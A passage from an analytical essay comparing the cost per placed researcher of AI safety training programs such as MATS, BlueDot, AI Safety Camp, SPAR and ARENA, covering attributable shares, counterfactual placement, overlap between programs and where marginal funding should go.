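| Kairos, all programs | About 80 people in full-time roles | No participant total |

The 80 percent for MATS comes from Kidd, who also reports that 10 percent of those alumni founded AI safety organizations or teams. In an earlier MATS survey, 78 percent of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 72 people replied, 46 percent of the alumni of the first four programs. The true rate could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others worked in the field, to 90 percent, if all of them did. MATS planned to look up the missing alumni from public sources, so nonresponse may affect Kidd's later figure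 less.

In that survey, 49 percent of respondents were working or interning on alignment, and 29 percent were doing research independently, without an employer. Independent researchers often live on short grants, so donors may have to keep paying for them. Similarly, MATS reports that 61 percent of scholars in the extension phase after the winter 2023–24 program were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and that a third were pursuing independent research.

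A newer survey doesn't settle the placement rate. MATS (2026) analyzed 123 replies from the third quarter of 2025. In one table, about 95 percent of respondents work at an AI safety organization and about 80 percent at a leading AI company, which would require counting many people in both groups. But the accompanying text gives "50–80%+" for AI safety organizations. MATS recommends treating the survey as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to answer.

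BlueDot Impact's figures are better in one respect, because they include a baseline. When the January 2022 course began, 18 of its 342 students already worked in AI safety. Two years later, BlueDot found 123 in such roles, a rise of 105, or 31 percent of the class.

BlueDot also compared those 105 people's careers with their original applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already had tentative plans to enter it, and BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner. The course accounts for 19 percent of the 105 careers if only the first 20 are counted. It is hard to believe that it accounts for all of them, because ChatGPT came out during those two years and the field grew quickly.

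BlueDot more recently claimed that 25 percent of graduates land impactful roles within six months. Thomas-Walters notes that BlueDot does not define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain its method.

The four ARENA jobs were due to start within four months of the course, which is too soon to judge a program for career changers. If half of the 24 people still looking eventually found work, the placement rate would rise from 12 to 48 percent.

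Kairos had an AI agent search for former participants with AI safety jobs, then checked each result by hand. It found about 80 across all its programs. SPAR alone has had rounds of about 160, over 300 and over 500 people, so 1,000 participants is a reasonable guess, which gives a placement rate of 8 percent. Many participants finished too recently to have found a job. Kairos also counts only full-time roles at organizations that meet a fairly high standard, so the rate would be higher under MATS's definition.

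### The cost at different attributable shares

The table shows each program's cost per participant divided by its placement rate, then by each of four possible values for the share of placements attributable to the program. The MATS cost includes permanent staff and the summer 2026 package.

| Program | Cost per participant | Placed | Share 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $52,100 | 80% | $65,000 | $130,000 | $261,000 | $651,000 |
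| ARENA 4.0, hired at once | $9,650 | 12% | $80,000 | $159,000 | $318,000 | $796,000 |
| ARENA 4.0, if half the seekers succeed | $9,650 | 48% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $199,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | $980 | 21% | $4,700 | $9,400 | $19,000 | $47,000 |
| SPAR | $310 | 8% | $3,900 | $7,800 | $15,500 | $39,000 |
| BlueDot | $740 | 31% | $2,400 | $4,800 | $9,600 | $24,000 |

BlueDot's cost per additional researcher is about $12,700 with an attributable share of 19 percent, and the camp's is $12,400 with a share of 38 percent. The near match is a coincidence, since the two organizations used different definitions and methods.

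To match the camp, MATS would need an attributable share about 14 times the camp's. If the camp's share is 38 percent, that is impossible, because MATS would need more than 500 percent. MATS can match the camp only if the camp's share is 7 percent or less. The two programs are about even if the camp converts 1.6 percent of participants, Arb's most conservative figure, and every placed MATS fellow has the career because of MATS.

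The $65,000 may even be too low for MATS. Many of the alumni counted in the 80 percent figure also had an extension, which at current rates adds about $35,000 for every fellow who starts. Including that raises the cost per placed fellow to about $109,000. But fellows do research during an extension, so not all of that money should count as a training cost.

Counting unpaid mentoring as a cost changes the comparison much more. The next table adds 30 hours of mentoring per MATS fellow at $200 an hour and about 25 hours per SPAR mentee. For the camp, it adds the earlier estimate for project leads, minus their stipends.

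| Compared with | Share MATS needs, cash only | With mentoring included |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | 27 times as high | 30 times as high |
| SPAR | 17 times as high | 1.1 to 3.7 times as high |
| AI Safety Camp | 14 times as high | 7 times as high |

For SPAR, the lower figure values mentors' time at $200 an hour and the higher one at $50. If SPAR's mentors are as senior as those at MATS and its attributable share is 40 percent, MATS would need an attributable share of only about 45 percent to match it. SPAR's placement rate is also a guess, so a funder who believes mentors are the scarcest resource has little reason to think SPAR is cheaper. BlueDot keeps its cost advantage because it pays its facilitators.

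The Center for AI Safety's modeling also favors cheap programs, for a similar reason. Among its three programs for machine learning professionals, cost per participant varied about 20-fold, while the estimated effect on what people researched varied about twofold, so cost affected the ranking much more. But staff based the effect estimates on practitioners' intuitions, not measurements, so the model can't show that expensive programs have only slightly larger effects. The center's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* presents its results as an aid to decisions, not as a final judgment of which programs are worthwhile.

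### People who would have succeeded anyway

A program can raise its placement rate by choosing better applicants, without teaching them anything. MATS made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort (MATS, 2026). People that strong have other ways into the field, so even a program with a high placement rate may be responsible for only a small share of its placements.

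Some evidence suggests that some participants would have entered alignment research without the training. In the survey of MATS's first four programs, 30 percent of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 percent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, so at least some people keep trying after a rejection.

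Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that those with a better option, such as a full-time job in the field, would presumably take it. This is fair, and suggests that most fellows were not about to be hired when they applied. It doesn't show that they would still have been outside the field two years later, and a program adds much less by bringing a researcher in six months early than by bringing in one who would otherwise never have joined. In MATS's alumni survey, 10 percent of respondents said the program had brought publication of their research forward by more than six months, but MATS gives no comparable figure for how much sooner alumni started their careers.

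The best available test would compare applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff would be the effect of the program. Thomas-Walters proposes this test, called a regression discontinuity design. None of the 17 programs in the audit has published one, although they all reject most applicants and keep their scores.

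MATS's selection data suggest this would work reasonably well. Application information explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. The ranking of applicants near the cutoff is therefore partly luck.

MATS also put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. If 80 percent of those with offers and 60 percent of those on the waiting list were working in AI safety after 18 months, the difference would be 20 points. That would give an attributable share of 25 percent and a cost of about $260,000 per additional researcher. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points either way, so the true cost could be from $150,000 to $870,000. Pooling several cohorts or programs would narrow that range.

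Comparing people who received offers with people on the waiting list would still slightly overstate MATS's effect, because mentors ranked the people with offers higher. But some people on the waiting list would join another fellowship, so the comparison would measure MATS against the next-best program rather than against no program.

Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done detailed internal studies of MATS's impact but never published them. These studies may contain a better estimate than anything public. ML4Good has since published an impact assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, but it has no comparison group either.

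If an alumnus takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have got, the field has not gained a researcher. In MATS's 2025 survey, 30 people credited the program with strengthening their résumés and 21 with giving them a mentor's reference, while 32 mentioned research or technical skills. Skills make someone a better researcher, but a stronger résumé or a reference may only affect who gets hired, though it can still save employers time.

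If half of all placements displace someone equally good, every cost in the table doubles and the ranking stays the same. The ranking would change only if displacement differed between programs, which is quite possible because alumni who start organizations create jobs for others.

### One researcher, several programs

Kidd's career shows how several programs can claim credit for the same person. According to Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Kidd helped run a university group, took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course (a forerunner of BlueDot's) and then joined the MATS pilot. An alumni survey at any of the three could reasonably count Kidd as a success.

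More than one program can also get credit for the same organization. Arb's study lists Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, as a project by people who met at AI Safety Camp. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says it would almost certainly not exist without MATS, and both accounts could be true.

Suppose someone takes BlueDot's course, does a project at SPAR and then becomes a MATS fellow. Donors have spent $740, $310 and $52,100 on this person, or $53,150 in total. If missing any one of the three programs would have made the person give up, each program has an attributable share of 100 percent. Calculating each program's cost per researcher separately would then count one additional researcher three times. The error is worst for the two cheaper programs, because their figures leave out the $52,100 later spent on the fellowship.

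Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* gives some idea of how common this is. Clay examined 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that 21.5 percent had done at least one other fellowship. Among 218 people from MATS, there were 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. If a different person made each move, these people make up 13 percent of the MATS profiles.

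The real overlap is probably larger, because Clay used LinkedIn, where people often leave out less prestigious programs, and because the nine fellowships don't include BlueDot's course. A commenter with data on MATS said that about 10 percent of each cohort had done MATS before. If so, 100 places produce only about 90 new alumni, which raises the cost per placed person from $65,000 to about $72,000.

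Asking researchers what influenced them avoids part of the problem, because they have to choose between programs. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for their top four career influences, without suggesting any. University groups came first, with 82 mentions. MATS got six and the online AI Safety Fundamentals course got five.

MATS had about 157 alumni from its first four programs, while BlueDot's January 2022 course alone had 342 students. Respondents therefore named MATS at least 2.5 times as often as BlueDot per person trained, and perhaps ten times as often if all of BlueDot's other students are counted. This supports the idea that MATS has a larger effect per person, though not 70 times larger, which is roughly the ratio of their costs. Because respondents mentioned each program so few times, the ratio of mentions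 per person could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

### Researchers differ in output

A few researchers may do most of the valuable work, which a simple count of researchers ignores. Kairos assumes this and concentrates on roughly the top tenth of SPAR's mentees. If Kairos is right, a round of 500 mentees is mainly a way to find about 50 people, and the average placement rate is a poor measure of the round's value.

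One measure of exceptional outcomes is the number of alumni who become founders. Ten percent of MATS alumni have done so, at a cost of about $521,000 per founder. AI Safety Camp's organizers had listed at least 13 founders among about 250 participants, or 5 percent, by the time of Arb's study. Even at the old format's $3,800 per participant, the cost is about $73,000 per founder. Two of the 13 are at Apollo, so the lists overlap. The founder of a small consultancy also counts the same in these figures as the founder of a leading research group.

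Spotting the best people early is hard. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The two strongest performers had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". This favors admitting many people to cheap programs and seeing who does well, but it also means a program can't easily save money by admitting only the people who will do best.

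Researchers' quality matters more once the cost of employing them after training is included. Arb estimates that nonprofit grants pay about $80,000 a year for an AI safety researcher, or $400,000 over five years. Adding training costs brings the total to about $412,000 for the camp's researcher. For a MATS researcher, the total is $465,000 if MATS deserves all the credit for producing the researcher, and $661,000 if it deserves 25 percent. To produce as much per dollar as the camp's researcher, the MATS researcher would have to be 13 percent more productive in the first case and 60 percent more in the second. Both seem possible, given that MATS fellows train full-time and work closely with a senior mentor.

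This calculation applies only when donors pay the researcher's salary. As Arb points out, donors get the later work for free if an AI company or a government hires the researcher. The difference in training costs then matters more.

### Successive stages and the next dollar

The strongest objection to ranking the formats is that they are successive stages of training. Comparing BlueDot with MATS on cost per researcher is then a bit like comparing a primary school with a medical school on cost per doctor. Arb makes the same point about its own comparison, calling programs at different stages complements.

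An average over past participants is a poor guide to where funders should put the next $100,000. They need to know which stage of training is short of capacity. If MATS is turning away good applicants, another hundred graduates from online courses will mostly add to the number it turns away. But if MATS can't find enough good fellows, a little money for online courses could do more than funding another MATS place.

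MATS appears to have plenty of applicants, but more money may not buy many more good places. Kidd says strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while the field lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the largest shortage was now of generalists rather than researchers. If these assessments are right, the averages overstate the value of an additional researcher at either stage.

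The applicant pool limits the remote programs too. At $980 a place, $1 million would pay for about 1,000 people at AI Safety Camp, but edition 10 had only 420 applicants. Admitting the 228 who didn't get in would have cost about $223,000. Project leads had already passed over those applicants, so a smaller share of them would probably have become researchers.

For a grant of that size, the camp could still be a better buy than a few more fellowships. Adding projects costs the camp about $280 to $500 per participant without stipends. If only 4 percent of the extra participants (about half of Arb's tracked rate) became researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, each new researcher would cost $7,000 to $12,500. At Kidd's marginal cost of $40,800 per extra place, MATS spends $51,000 per placed fellow, even if it gets full credit for every placement. But if the camp's new researchers need a place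 at MATS before anyone will hire them, the $51,000 has to be added to the camp's cost per researcher.
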